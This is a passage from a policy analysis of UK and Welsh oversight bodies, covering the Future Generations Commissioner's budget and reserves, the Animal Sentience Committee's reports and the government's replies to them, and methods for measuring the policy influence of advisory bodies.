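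The ratio is striking, but it doesn't show how much funding is enough, because the office advises and reviews rather than running services. The way ministers set the budget is more worrying. Each year the commissioner submits a statutory estimate of what the office needs. For 2024–25 Walker asked for £1,890,600. Ministers initially allocated £280,600 less, a shortfall of about 15%, then cut the shortfall to 11.25% by adding small sums during the year, including £15,000 for phones and laptops. The office's final funding was lower than the year before, even though eight more public bodies came under the Act in 2024.

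At a February 2026 hearing, transcribed in the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026), Walker said that the estimate often goes in after ministers have reached draft conclusions about the budget. The office then gets a standard 2% rise, like everybody else, and Walker said it was usually difficult to see that the estimate had changed anything. Another Senedd committee had recommended giving the office more certainty about future years. When a member of the Senedd suggested that the office was still working from budget to budget, Walker agreed that this had not changed.

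A funding formula would leave ministers with less discretion. Jones proposed legally requiring every public body covered by the Act to contribute 0.1% of its budget, which would raise about £30 million. Haines reports Jones's argument that without this duty, a government that wanted to "hobble" the office could withhold its funding. The principle seems better than the rate, because £30 million is nearly nineteen times the office's current funding and would come out of hospital and council budgets. A levy of 0.01% would raise about £3 million, nearly doubling the office's funding, and a body with a £100 million budget would pay only £10,000.

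#### Earning money elsewhere

The office has also raised £2.9 million from outside sources over nine years, or roughly £320,000 a year. Most of it comes from a leadership academy for young people, where sponsors pay for places. One sponsor, the Principality Building Society, contributes about £40,000 a year.

Outside income makes the office less dependent on ministers but creates new dependencies. The commissioner has to assess the performance of some of the academy's sponsors, including Natural Resources Wales, Public Health Wales and the Welsh Government itself. The sums are probably too small to change a verdict. The greater risk may be that the academy distracts the office from its core work, which Mick Antoniw, a Labour MS, asked about at the February hearing. Walker replied that it was "absolutely not" a distraction, because training people to use the Act is part of the job and the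 money pays for things the office could not otherwise do. He was also considering charging organisations outside the public sector for training. That would be safer than taking fees from the bodies he oversees, as long as paying customers did not crowd out the others.

### The rule on reserves

A section 20 review costs extra in the year it happens. The office used to save money in quieter years to pay for planned reviews. After a change in accounting rules, it "can no longer hold cash ahead of need", according to the annual report of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. It now draws its Welsh Government grant only when it has bills to pay.

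The office's accounts for 2024–25 show the effect. It spent £1.634 million but drew only £1.534 million in cash, so the deficit in its general fund grew from £32,000 to £132,000. The office stayed within its budget, using 97% of what ministers had given it, but had not yet drawn the cash to cover all its bills.

Governments have good reason to dislike public bodies holding unspent money, which could be used elsewhere in the meantime. But the rule suits organisations whose costs are much the same every year, and a commissioner's most important work is occasional. Walker must now fit a review into a single year's budget or ask ministers for more. One of his predecessor's two reviews looked at how the Welsh Government was applying the Act. A commissioner who wanted to repeat that review might have to ask ministers to fund an investigation of their own government.

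The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee called this situation "unacceptable" in March 2026. It wanted the government to find a way for the commissioner to carry over reserves, and expected an answer before the Senedd dissolved in April. It also asked the next government to consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner directly. It noted that ministers do not fund the Auditor General in this way, and that their control of the commissioner's budget could affect how candid the commissioner's advice is. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible, had told the committee in December 2025 that there might be "adjustments" to the funding of reviews, but did not say what they would be.

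#### What has happened since

The election in May 2026 brought in a new Welsh Government. Plaid Cymru's manifesto had promised to review the Act, and in July the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales offered to help in *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new ministers. The briefing mentions neither the reserves rule nor appointment by the Senedd, so whether either is addressed probably depends on how broad the review is. There is still time to legislate, since Walker serves until 2030 and the Senedd committee wanted any new law in place by early 2029 so that it would apply to the next commissioner.

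The rule on reserves has made formal reviews harder to plan and pay for, but has not prevented them. By November 2026 the office's website had a page for another one, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026), named Project Ynni after the Welsh word for energy.

If the Senedd controlled the appointment and the budget, the governing party could still choose a mild commissioner or approve a small budget, because it usually has more members than any other party. But it would have to do so in a committee, where opposition members could object on the record, and this is an advantage over a private decision by the minister under review. A more modest change would leave the appointment with ministers and give parliament a veto. The UK already does this for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. The Chancellor can appoint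 or dismiss its chair only with the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee.

### When parliament holds the controls

The Environmental Audit Committee belongs to the House of Commons, so ministers do not appoint its members, pay its staff or approve its reports. Since 2010 the whole House has elected the chairs of most select committees by secret ballot, after the parties agree how to divide the posts. Each party then elects its own MPs to the remaining seats. Before this reform the whips, who manage party discipline, had much more say in who was chosen. Under the committee's standing order, members keep their seats until the end of the parliament unless the House decides otherwise.

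The weakness is that committee seats are shared out in proportion to the parties' strength in the Commons, so a government with a majority there normally has a majority on the committee too. If its MPs voted together, they could remove a paragraph from a report, reject the whole report or refuse to start an inquiry. Many of them hope to become ministers, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism of the government.

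In practice, a government majority on a committee matters less than it might seem. Select committees agree most of their reports without a vote, partly because a unanimous report is harder for ministers to dismiss. The Environmental Audit Committee had a large Labour majority in 1997 and still criticised the Labour government in its first report. A majority seldom stops criticism altogether, but it probably limits it, because a report that has to satisfy government MPs is unlikely to condemn the policy on which their party has just won an election.

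An opposition chair provides some balance, because the chair leads the questioning and speaks for the committee in public. The committee had one for its first two decades, with Conservatives chairing it under the Labour governments and Labour MPs from 2010 to 2019. The post then went to the governing party, first to the Conservative Philip Dunne in 2020 and then to Labour's Toby Perkins after the 2024 election. Commons rules reserve the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines spending, for the opposition, but they don't do the same for the environmental committee. Anyone copying the model should reserve the chair for the opposition from the start.

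The committee can also draw on the National Audit Office, which audits government departments. The head of that office is an officer of the House of Commons, and Parliament approves its funding, so its staff have little to fear from the departments they study. They have written briefings for the committee, and some have worked in its secretariat on loan. This gives busy MPs access to people who can read a department's accounts and know where to look. But the audit office works mainly for the Public Accounts Committee, and its staff examine how well departments carry out a policy, not whether the policy was a good idea. They are most useful to the environmental committee when ministers have set a target that auditors can check.

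### Evidence from fiscal councils

Three bodies are too few to show whether stronger controls lead to better results. Economists have tested a similar question on fiscal councils, which are independent bodies, such as the Office for Budget Responsibility, that check a government's budget plans and forecasts. Dozens of countries have one, and their designs vary in ways that researchers can code, such as legal independence, staffing and media presence. Governments tend to predict smaller deficits than they end up with, and researchers can compare the size of that error in countries with and without a council.

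In *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Debrun and Kinda (2014) built a dataset of fiscal councils and used regressions across countries to relate the councils' features to budget results. Well-designed councils were associated with stronger public finances and more accurate forecasts. The features that seemed to matter included independence from politics in day-to-day operations, a strong presence in public debate, and an explicit mandate to monitor budget rules. Using the 2016 edition of the same dataset, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) found in *Independent Fiscal Councils* that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with their budget rules.

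Beetsma and colleagues called their evidence tentative. Many of the councils were only a few years old and they differed widely, so the direction of the results is more reliable than any estimate of their size. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that already intends to control its deficit is more likely to create a strong council and respect its independence. And many European councils date from the years after the euro crisis, when new EU rules and nervous lenders were already pushing governments towards caution.

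The findings may not hold for animals or future generations for two further reasons. A budget forecast proves right or wrong within a year or two, so a fiscal council can build a reputation for accuracy and a finance minister can lose one. Nobody can check in the same way whether ministers had all due regard to the welfare of deer. Fiscal councils also have a powerful audience in investors, who may charge a government more to borrow if they stop believing its figures, whereas ministers who ignore a report on hens face no comparable penalty.

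The result on public debate may carry over best, because publicity is the main sanction these bodies all have. Publicity also depends on who employs the staff. In 2024–25 the Welsh commissioner's office issued 29 statements and press releases and counted 88 pieces of media coverage. The Animal Sentience Committee can also issue press notices, but under its terms of reference journalists' questions must go first to the secretariat at Defra.

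## Running a review: the Animal Sentience Committee in practice

The Animal Sentience Committee starts each review by finding out what ministers are doing, because no law obliges departments to tell it. According to its web page, members talk to departments to build an overview of "all emerging, current and recent policy decisions of potential interest", then use triage to choose a few for detailed study. The page gives no criteria for the triage, so an outsider can't tell why the committee has reported on a glue trap law but not on any trade deal.

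The members then need information, but departments don't have to answer their questions. If one refuses, the committee's only sanction is to record the refusal in its report, which would embarrass a minister only if an MP or a journalist noticed. Mostly the committee relies on officials wanting its help. Its page gives them an email address for advice when they follow the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for weighing a policy's costs and benefits. An official who writes in at that stage may improve a policy before anyone outside government has seen it. But there is no public record of this work, which is awkward because people judge the committee by its reports.

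Small teams of members write the reports. The chair, Michael Seals, then writes to the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, the select committee that scrutinises Defra, to tell its MPs when the government's reply is due. The letter takes little effort and gives the MPs a date on which to start asking questions.

By April 2026 the committee had listed ten reports in just under three years. That is between three and four a year, about half the six to eight expected in the draft terms of reference. It had also listed seven letters, which bring the total to about six documents a year.

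### What it has examined

| Report | Mainly about | State of the policy when the committee reported |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (Low Welfare Activities Abroad) Act | Animals in tourism | Act passed, details still to come |
| Renters (Reform) Bill | Pets | Bill before Parliament |
| Veterinary Medicines Regulations | Medicines for many kinds of animal | Revision of rules from 2013 |
| Online Safety Act | Films of cruelty | Act passed |
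| Enforcement of animal welfare law | All animals | System already running |
| Dogs (Protection of Livestock) (Amendment) Bill | Dogs that attack livestock | Bill before Parliament |
| Animal Welfare (Import of Dogs, Cats and Ferrets) Bill | Imported pets | Bill before Parliament |
| XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act | Dogs | Ban in force |
| Restriction of lead in ammunition | Wildlife, and livestock put down by shooting | Decision made eight months earlier |
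| Glue Traps (Offences) Act | Rodents | Act in force since July 2024 |

Five of the ten reports dealt with a law or decision that ministers had already settled, and only three with a bill that Parliament could still amend. The lead ammunition report came out 20 days before the new regulations took effect. The committee's later findings on deer and grey squirrels, published in November 2026, also came after the policies had been decided. Defra had published its squirrel policy on 29 January and its deer policy soon afterwards, according to the UK government's *New measures to help woodlands through improved deer management*.

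A late report can still be useful. In its glue trap report, *Views on animals as sentient beings* (2026), the committee found that shops and websites were still selling the traps, some rebranded as insect traps. It also saw a new opportunity to restrict sales, because ministers had recently cleared the way for Scotland to ban them, after saying in 2022 that a sales ban would not work without coordination across the UK. Nobody could have written that report while the original bill was before Parliament. But the committee has so few working days that each late report takes time from other work, and a bill is much easier to change than an Act.

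### Small and safe subjects

A critic could say that the committee sticks to matters that won't annoy anyone. Three of its ten reports are mainly about dogs or include them in the title, and a fourth is about tenants' pets. None is mainly about farm animals, by far the largest group of animals that people keep, although the enforcement report covers them at some length. *Animals (Low Welfare Activities Abroad) Act report* (Nicol and Bennett, 2024) is seven sentences long and finds "no significant negative implications" in a law meant to protect animals from cruel tourist attractions.

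The critic's case is weaker for the letters. The planning letter criticised one of the government's most important bills. In another letter, Meredith and Hawkins (2026) compared how ten British laws define "animal" and said the differences could not be justified scientifically. For example, researchers who experiment on crabs need no licence, because the law on animal experiments covers octopuses but not crabs and their relatives. The letter recommended bringing four laws into line with the Sentience Act's definition, which would extend the rules on farm animals to fish. That would be a substantial and expensive change. The 126 academics and professionals who wrote to ministers in November 2026 asked for much the same thing.

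The letter on animal experiments was more cautious. The Animal Sentience Committee (2026) sent it to MPs on 18 December 2025, after the government had published a strategy for replacing animals in science. Seals asked ministers to clarify what might count as "exceptional circumstances" and to attract enough private money to carry out the plan. According to Beyond The Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, the committee also wanted the government to prioritise the procedures that use the most animals or cause the most severe harm. It planned to invite the policy teams in and to report later on whether they had given due regard.

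But ministers don't have to answer any of these letters. The duty to reply in section 3 of the Act applies only when the committee publishes a report under section 2. When Seals sent MPs the letter on definitions, he told them it was not "a formal report that requires a government response". So the committee has tended to address big and contentious subjects in letters, which ministers can ignore more easily than reports. The enforcement report is the main exception.

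The committee may have good reasons for sending letters, which are quicker to write and can offer early thoughts on an unfinished strategy. But the Act sets no minimum length for a report. If seven sentences on tourism counted as a report, the planning letter could have been one too, and ministers would then have owed Parliament a reply. The distinction is already unclear, since the UK government (2026) introduced its formal response on pet imports as a reply to a "letter". Unless the committee has a reason to avoid a reply, it should probably publish its more important letters as short reports.

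### What happened to the planning letter

The Animal Sentience Committee's *Planning policy changes, including the Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025) came out on 24 June, while the bill was still in Parliament. The bill let developers pay into a Nature Restoration Fund instead of negotiating protections for wildlife site by site. Natural England, the government's nature agency, would spend the money on Environmental Delivery Plans, each of which had to improve the environment overall.

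The committee objected that this treats "biodiversity" as a single thing and overlooks individual animals. A plan could allow the destruction of land where badgers and hares live if it created better habitat elsewhere. There might be more animals overall, but that would not help the ones that the diggers kill or drive out. In its letter, the committee accepted that people need houses and that some of this harm may be inevitable. It made fairly modest suggestions, such as building outside the breeding season, putting tunnels under roads and checking that new estates have room to exercise a dog.

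The Committee overstated the law in its letter to ministers, as the animal charities had done before it. It wrote that paying all due regard to animals was "incumbent on the government", but the Act puts no such duty on ministers.

Eleven weeks later, Baroness Hodgson of Abinger tabled two amendments in the House of Lords. One would have added animal welfare to the matters covered by spatial development strategies, plans for where to build in an area. The other stated that an Environmental Delivery Plan "must pay due regard to the welfare of animals". The explanatory notes to both, printed in the House of Lords' *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025), give the committee's letter as the reason for the amendments.

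It is unclear what became of the amendments. Peers usually withdraw amendments at committee stage after hearing the minister's answer, and no evidence has emerged that either of these changed the bill. The letter probably didn't change the law, but it gave a legislator an argument and an official source to cite, which is part of what a reporting body hopes for. It did so in less time than ministers have taken to reply to some of the committee's formal reports.

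Campaigners also used the committee's letter. Protect the Wild quoted it in *Animal Sentience Committee raises concerns over Labour's pay-to-trash plans*, which attacked the bill as "pure capitalism, plain and simple", although the committee had broadly welcomed the bill's commitment to nature. The shooting press later similarly presented the committee's findings on deer as support for the cull.

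### The enforcement report and its reply

The committee's most ambitious report examines whether the UK's animal welfare laws are enforced. Three members, Anna Meredith, Richard Cooper and Christine Nicol, wrote it between November 2024 and February 2025. The Animal Sentience Committee (2025) found that enforcement depends heavily on where an animal is kept. Laboratory animals have their own inspectors, all with veterinary or medical qualifications, and licence fees raise about £5 million a year to pay for the system. Most farms need no licence, and those that officials consider low risk are unlikely to be inspected. The committee describes a "stark" contrast in the treatment of rats and mice, which have strong protection in laboratories but very little in warehouses.

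The members understood that the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA), which works for Defra, had set targets for farm inspections, but they had trouble finding out what the targets were. Although the committee is statutory and has its secretariat in Defra, the members had to turn to an outside group, the Animal Law Foundation, which had obtained limited information through freedom of information requests. A legal right to documents would have helped them more than a larger budget.

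The committee considered that due regard, the test set by the Act, "has been given in policy decisions", but found the enforcement structures partly inconsistent. It recommended a wholesale review of enforcement and listed 16 points for the review to consider, or for ministers to act on in the meantime.

The UK government replied on 16 June 2025. The reply is polite and fairly detailed, and says "we agree" often enough to leave a casual reader thinking that ministers had accepted most of the report. To find out what they accepted, a reader has to set each request beside what ministers said they would do about it. The rule below ignores thanks and general agreement and looks only for a decision:

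- **Accepted:** ministers say they will do all of it, or already do.
- **Partly accepted:** ministers say they will do some of it, or already do.
- **Deferred:** ministers promise only to consider the matter, explore it or wait for another review.
- **Rejected:** ministers say they will not do it, or choose to do something else instead.
- **Not answered:** ministers never say what will happen to the request.

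| No. | What the committee asked for | What ministers said | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A central body to direct enforcement | Not required; "costly and slow to implement" | Rejected |
| 2 | Minimum resources for enforcement | Not required | Rejected |
| 3 | Licences and regular inspections for farms | No long-term decision before a review of farm regulation | Deferred |
| 4 | Publication of the criteria for risk-based inspections | Councils already publish star ratings for other licensed businesses | Not answered |
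| 5 | A review of how animal premises register | No such review "at this stage" | Rejected |
| 6 | Inspection protocols for pest control | The idea has merit; they will keep it under review | Deferred |
| 7 | An independent review of trapping and killing under general licences | A description of the present licences | Not answered |
| 8 | Risk-based checks on individual licences, and open reporting | Checks are already risk-based; Natural England supports open reporting "in principle" | Partly accepted |
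| 9 | One central place to report suspected offences | Other work has priority | Rejected |
| 10 | A yearly public report on offences and prosecutions | They will help councils build a standard set of farm data | Partly accepted |
| 11 | Proper use of penalty notices, with limits on repeat use | Guidance exists; no mention of limits | Partly accepted |
| 12 | Central training, and at least two trained people per council | They have funded some training and will consider more | Partly accepted |
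| 13 | A change in the law on seized animals | They are exploring the barriers | Deferred |
| 14 | A review of APHA's role in enforcement | A wider review "may" look at it | Deferred |
| 15 | A minimum period for reviewing welfare codes | They will consider updating some codes if resources allow | Deferred |
| 16 | A route for welfare science into codes and inspections | They agree and describe what they already do | Accepted |

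Ministers accepted one recommendation, for something they said was already happening. They partly accepted four, deferred five, rejected four and left two unanswered.

A strict count, which includes only new promises to carry out a recommendation in full, gives zero out of 16. A generous count, which includes whatever ministers accepted in whole or in part, even things they already did, gives five out of 16, or 31%. A press officer could add the five deferrals and announce that the government was acting on or considering 63% of the recommendations. All three figures come from the same reply, so an uptake rate means little unless whoever calculated it also publishes the counting rule.

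Some of the codes are debatable. The third recommendation, on farm licences, could count as rejected, because ministers said they wanted vets to advise farmers "rather than a new inspection or audit". The eleventh could count as deferred, because ministers said they were reviewing the penalties. If this method is used on a larger set of replies, two people should code them separately and publish the cases where they disagreed.

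The count also leaves out the main recommendation, which was for a wholesale review. Ministers numbered and answered only the 16 supporting points. They said they were reviewing enforcement tools such as penalty notices, but that is a much narrower exercise. The committee had made this omission easy by listing the supporting points and leaving its most important request in the paragraph above. A reporting body should number its own recommendations and put the main one first.

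A simple count also hides how much the recommendations differ in size. The ones ministers rejected would mostly have created a new body, a new system or a spending commitment. The ones they accepted were mostly cheap or already under way. This fits the cynical theory that advice succeeds only when it asks for no real concession, but a shortage of government money would also explain it. Ministers did announce one new step when they rejected the central body, an audit programme to check how councils enforce the law on farm animals. The reply doesn't show whether they had planned the audits before the report.

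Even the unanswered recommendations led ministers to make two concessions about general licences, which let people kill certain wild animals without applying for permission. Ministers conceded that they could not fully guarantee that users follow the conditions, and that there is "minimal regulation" of how competent people must be to shoot wild birds under these licences. Both admissions are on the public record, where the committee or an MP can quote them. The committee has since returned to shooters' competence in its findings on deer and squirrels. It raised enforcement again in its spring 2026 letter on the animal welfare strategy, which also complained that the strategy had few measures of performance, according to Beyond The Vote (2026). Ministers did not have to answer these points because the committee made them in a letter.

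### Replies that note and replies that consider

The reply on lead ammunition contains even less. In the UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report* (2026), ministers write nine times that they "note" a view of the committee's. Their only new promise is to monitor the shooting industry's guidance for its own members. They had little left to concede because they had made their decision in June 2025.

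Ministers did give a proper answer to one of the committee's concerns, that three years might be too short for people who put down livestock to change their ammunition. They replied that the Health and Safety Executive, which drew up the restriction, had consulted these people and had already extended the period for bullets from 18 months. The committee also suggested that licensing might provide a way to restrict lead airgun pellets. The Home Office controls firearms licences, but the reply came from Defra ministers, who noted the suggestion without saying whether anyone had passed it on. If a recommendation needs two departments, the reporting body should name both and ask for a joint reply.

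The committee asked only that "consideration is given" to a UK-wide ban on the sale of glue traps. The UK government replied that the idea had merit and "is being considered". Under the rule used for the enforcement reply, this counts as full acceptance, although shops can still sell the traps. The committee could have asked for a ban by a particular date, which ministers would have had to accept or refuse.

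Ministers also said that they would need a new Act to ban sales in England and would have to find a suitable opportunity in Parliament. The UK Parliament had published an MP's bill for that purpose, the *Sale and Supply of Glue Traps (Prohibition) Bill* (2026), six days before the reply appeared, but the reply doesn't mention it. Bills of this kind rarely pass without government support, but ministers could have said whether they would support this one.

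### Was the glue trap reply late?

The committee published its glue trap report on 13 March 2026, and the reply appeared on GOV.UK, the government's website, on 7 September, 178 days later. The legal limit is three months, excluding prorogation and recesses that both Houses share, so some of those 178 days may not count.

| Step | Days to leave out | Deadline so far |
|---|---|---|
| Three months beginning on 13 March | None | 12 June |
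| Easter recess, 27 March to 12 April | 17 | 29 June |
| Prorogation, 30 April to 12 May | 13 | 12 July |
| Whitsun recess, 22 to 31 May | 10 | 22 July |

TheyWorkForYou's *Adjournment (Easter, May Bank Holiday and Whitsun)* (2026) gives the Easter dates for the Commons, and Westminster Brief's *Arrangement of Business* shows that the Lords planned to be away on the same days. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 29th April 2026* (2026) records the prorogation, and the UK Parliament's *Recess dates and non-sitting periods* gives the later recesses. The Commons left for the summer before 22 July, but the Lords stayed until the 23rd, so 22 July still counted towards the time limit.

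Seals had told MPs to expect the reply earlier, by 9 July, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from the Animal Sentience Committee regarding their two new reports* (2026). His date matches the count above without the 13 days of prorogation, which came after he wrote. A committee that announces a deadline should therefore recheck it whenever Parliament's calendar changes.

If ministers laid the reply before Parliament on 7 September, it was only eight days late, because the Act's count also excludes 24 July to 31 August. The deadline applies to the day the reply was laid, but GOV.UK gives only the date it went online.

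Two replies from the previous winter show why the difference matters. Ministers owed one on pet imports by 5 January 2026 and one on dogs and livestock by 8 January, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from the Animal Sentience Committee regarding its report* (2025) and a separate Beyond The Vote summary. Both replies appeared on GOV.UK on 13 January. But ministers had laid both before Parliament on 16 December, as the animal welfare minister told the parliamentary libraries in a letter, *Submission of Animal Sentience Committee reports* (Hayman, 2025). Anyone relying on the GOV.UK dates would have wrongly concluded that ministers had missed both legal deadlines.

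The glue trap reply could be a third case like this, but only if it took at least 47 days to put online, compared with 28 for the winter replies. It was therefore probably late. The Commons' daily list of papers laid would show whether it was. The lead ammunition reply may also have been late, though the gap is smaller. It was due on 21 July by the same count and went online on 31 July, when both Houses were away.

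The other replies had a mixed record. The reply on XL Bullies appeared on 25 March 2026, about three weeks before the date Hayman had given. The enforcement reply took 112 days, which is close to its deadline after subtracting the spring recesses listed in the UK Parliament's *House of Commons recess dates*. The UK government's reply to the seven sentences on tourism is dated October 2024, eight months after the report. A general election and two recesses explain much of that delay, but probably not all. In April 2026, the committee's page did not list this reply. It also listed no reply to the report on veterinary medicines, so the government may not have replied, or the page may have omitted its reply.

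A reply can also meet the legal deadline but come too late for any concessions to go into the bill. The committee published its report on dogs and livestock on 2 September 2025. The bill finished its passage through Parliament on 5 December, according to the UK government, and ministers laid their reply eleven days later, well within the legal limit. For reports on bills, a drafter could require a reply within three months or before the next stage of debate, whichever comes first.

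## Measuring influence on policy

A government's reply to a reporting body shows what ministers were prepared to put in writing, but anyone deciding whether the body deserves its budget needs to know what ministers did because of it. That requires comparing what they did with the counterfactual, which is what they would have done if the body had not existed. Nobody can observe what the UK government would have done without the Animal Sentience Committee, for example, so evaluators use substitutes.

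| Measure | What the evaluator does | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake rate | Counts the recommendations that ministers accept or carry out | Which kinds of request succeed | Whether ministers would have acted anyway |
| Mentions in debates | Finds and reads references to the body in parliament | Whether politicians use its work, and what for | Whether any decision changed |
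| Interviews | Asks officials, ministers and members what happened | Influence that leaves no public trace | How far memory and self-interest colour the answers |
| Tracing one decision | Follows a policy from draft to draft | Whether the advice arrived in time and reached the right people | Whether the case is typical |
| Comparison across countries | Compares countries with different bodies, or none | Whether a pattern holds widely | Whether the body caused it |

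### Counting accepted recommendations

Hindmoor, Larkin and Kennon pointed out in *Assessing the Influence of Select Committees in the UK* that people who praised the House of Commons' select committees had little evidence beyond anecdotes. They tried to gather better evidence for one committee, Education and Skills, by combining interviews with numerical proxies for its influence between 1997 and 2005.

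The best-known count is in *Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London. They studied seven committees from 1997 to 2010 and coded each recommendation by the action requested, the size of the change, the ministers' reply and whether the change later happened. Ministers accepted about 40% of the recommendations, and governments carried out a similar share. Requests for small changes did better, but around a third of those for significant changes also succeeded. Interviewees also talked about committees "generating fear".

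That last figure counts against the cynical theory but doesn't refute it, because a government may already want a big change when a committee recommends it. The match between the 40% accepted and the share carried out is also less reassuring than it looks, because the two figures need not describe the same recommendations. Ministers can accept a recommendation and forget it, or reject one and adopt it three years later.

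Lynch and Whitaker (2019), in *Select Committees and Brexit*, adapted the method to the government's replies on Brexit, a highly divisive subject. They found that committees still usually agreed without a vote. The exception was the committee on leaving the EU, which they call the most divided of recent times.

The Climate Change Committee seems to influence policy much less than the select committees do. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) analysed the UK government's responses to the committee's annual progress reports from 2009 to 2020, using written acceptance as a proxy for impact. The government accepted 23% of the recommendations, and only 2% in full, according to *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*, a summary from the Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research.

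Yet CCCEP's *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change*, a policy brief written ten years after the Climate Change Act, concluded that the same committee had a strong influence and that its statutory advice "has generally been followed". Both verdicts can be right, because they cover different advice. The statutory advice includes the level of each carbon budget, which is one number for a five-year period, and a minister who sets a different level from the one recommended has to publish the reasons. The progress reports contain hundreds of requests to many departments, and a lot of these requests would cost money soon. Counting every recommendation equally gives very little weight to the carbon budget, which is probably the most important thing the committee advises on. Another, less flattering explanation is that ministers set carbon budgets years ahead, so accepting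 one mostly commits their successors, whereas they would have to act on a home insulation policy themselves.

The 40% for select committees and the 23% for the Climate Change Committee cover different kinds of advice, coded by different rules, so they do not show that select committees have nearly twice the influence. Coding rules greatly affect such figures, as the enforcement reply to the Animal Sentience Committee showed.

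Rates are more useful for comparing recommendations made by the same body. Among the Climate Change Committee's recommendations on cutting emissions, those that involved more than one policy area were over four times as likely to succeed. Among those on adapting to a warmer climate, repetition was the only significant predictor of success, and ministers were nearly five times as likely to accept a recommendation the committee had made before. Accepted recommendations of both kinds also tended to be short and clear, with one action and a named recipient.

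CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025), a briefing from a UK centre for research on climate and society, therefore tells advisory bodies to be tenacious. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than "five times" suggests, because a committee may repeat the requests it thinks ministers are coming round to and drop the hopeless ones. The evidence for clear wording has a similar problem, since requests that are easy to grant are also easier to word clearly. Still, both habits take little effort, so a body loses little by trying them even if they don't make ministers more likely to accept its recommendations.

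In the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *The effectiveness and influence of the select committee system* (2019), Meg Hillier, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, warned that judging committees mainly by the share of their recommendations that the government accepts would create "a perverse incentive". A committee could raise that share by asking for less. She added that a government's refusal doesn't make a recommendation wrong.

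The chairs also wanted each department to send a yearly memorandum on its progress in carrying out recommendations, both to its own committee and to cross-cutting committees such as Environmental Audit. Small teams of committee staff currently have to find out for themselves what happened. The memoranda would make it much easier to measure implementation, which Dudley and her colleagues left for future research. Departments would be assessing their own progress, so the committee should check a sample.

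### A hypothetical count

Suppose a reporting body makes 100 recommendations and ministers accept 40, including 30 they had already planned to carry out. The uptake rate is 40%, but the body has caused only 10 changes. These numbers and the variations below are invented.

| Hypothetical body | Recommendations | Accepted | Already planned | Uptake rate | Added effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original body | 100 | 40 | 30 | 40% | 10 |
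| It also asks for 50 more things that ministers already plan | 150 | 90 | 80 | 60% | 10 |
| It leaves out everything that ministers already plan | 70 | 10 | 0 | 14% | 10 |

All three versions change government policy by the same amount. Judged by uptake, the timid version looks successful because ministers accept most of its recommendations, while the version that makes no useless recommendations looks like a failure. A funder who set an uptake target of 50% would be paying for the 50 useless recommendations in the second row.

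The added effect is also an incomplete measure, because it counts all changes equally. Another body might make 20 ambitious recommendations and win two, neither of which ministers had planned. Its uptake rate would be 10% and its added effect would be two. If one of the two ended a practice that harmed millions of hens, it would be worth more than ten amendments to guidance. An evaluator can allow for this by scoring the problem each recommendation addresses for how many animals or people it affects and how badly. They should do this before seeing the government's reply, or they'll be tempted to score the accepted recommendations as important.

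The hard part is establishing that ministers had already planned those 30. Ministers tend to say that they had planned a change before the body recommended it, and the body tends to credit its own advice. A draft bill, budget line or internal plan dated before the review can settle the question. It would be better for the department to write down its intentions when a review opens and lodge them with an auditor until the reply is published. The Animal Sentience Committee could ask for this, although it has no power to require it.

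Even dated plans can hide the body's influence, because officials may have changed them in anticipation of its recommendations. If 12 of the 30 planned changes entered the department's plans only after officials heard that the body was taking an interest, the true effect on the accepted recommendations is 22 rather than 10. Officials may also have fixed other problems so early that the body never had to mention them, and those fixes are not among the 100. In the extreme case, a body that every department feared would have little left to recommend, and an evaluator who counted recommendations would conclude that it did almost nothing.

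A body with no other evidence of influence can therefore easily claim that officials anticipated its advice, so anyone who makes this claim should support it with testimony from officials or with policy drafts.

### Asking the people involved

Much of *Selective Influence* is about effects that Russell and Benton could not count. Besides getting recommendations accepted, committees contributed to public debate, gathered expert evidence, and drew ministers' attention to subjects they had neglected. They mediated disputes between parts of government, held ministers to account, exposed failures and made officials nervous. A table of accepted recommendations would miss these other effects, which Russell and Benton learned about only by asking.

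*Select committees under scrutiny*, a study of the 2010–15 parliament by the Institute for Government, a think tank, also relied on interviews (more than 40). It concentrated on the defence and home affairs committees and a special commission on banking standards. It concluded that committees should spend more time building expertise and relationships and be slower to resort to their formal powers. It also argued that an inquiry could change things before it produced a report, and recommended predictable scrutiny and "pester power". This fits the finding on repeated climate recommendations, and even a small body can repeat a request.

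They were less impressed by how committees learn, because committees seemed "remarkably uninterested" in feedback on their work. Departments have little reason to commission an evaluation that credits MPs with a good change. Neither side keeps the records an evaluator would want, so anyone evaluating the work ten years later has to rely on people's memories. The Animal Sentience Committee's early advice to officials could also go unrecorded. The committee could keep a private log of who asked for help, when, and what they then changed. This would take minutes, and the committee could publish the entries on each policy once that policy was final.

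Interviews can give a misleading picture of a body's influence. Members tend to remember its successes. Ministers may play down a committee's part in a popular decision. Civil servants may exaggerate that part out of politeness, or because citing the committee's insistence helps them win arguments with the Treasury. Interviewers can reduce these problems by asking for particulars, such as which paragraph changed, in which week, and who else was pressing for the change. They can also ask officials why a policy changed before naming the body being studied.

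Combining interviews with a count gives some protection against both kinds of error. Dudley (2024), the doctoral thesis behind the 23% figure, reviewed 700 of the Climate Change Committee's recommendations and more than 300 documents. It used a regression on the government's written responses, and 36 interviews to find out when officials had used the advice. If an official remembers being persuaded by a recommendation that the written response rejected, either the official has misremembered or the count has missed a case of influence.

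### Why the Environmental Audit Committee's influence was limited

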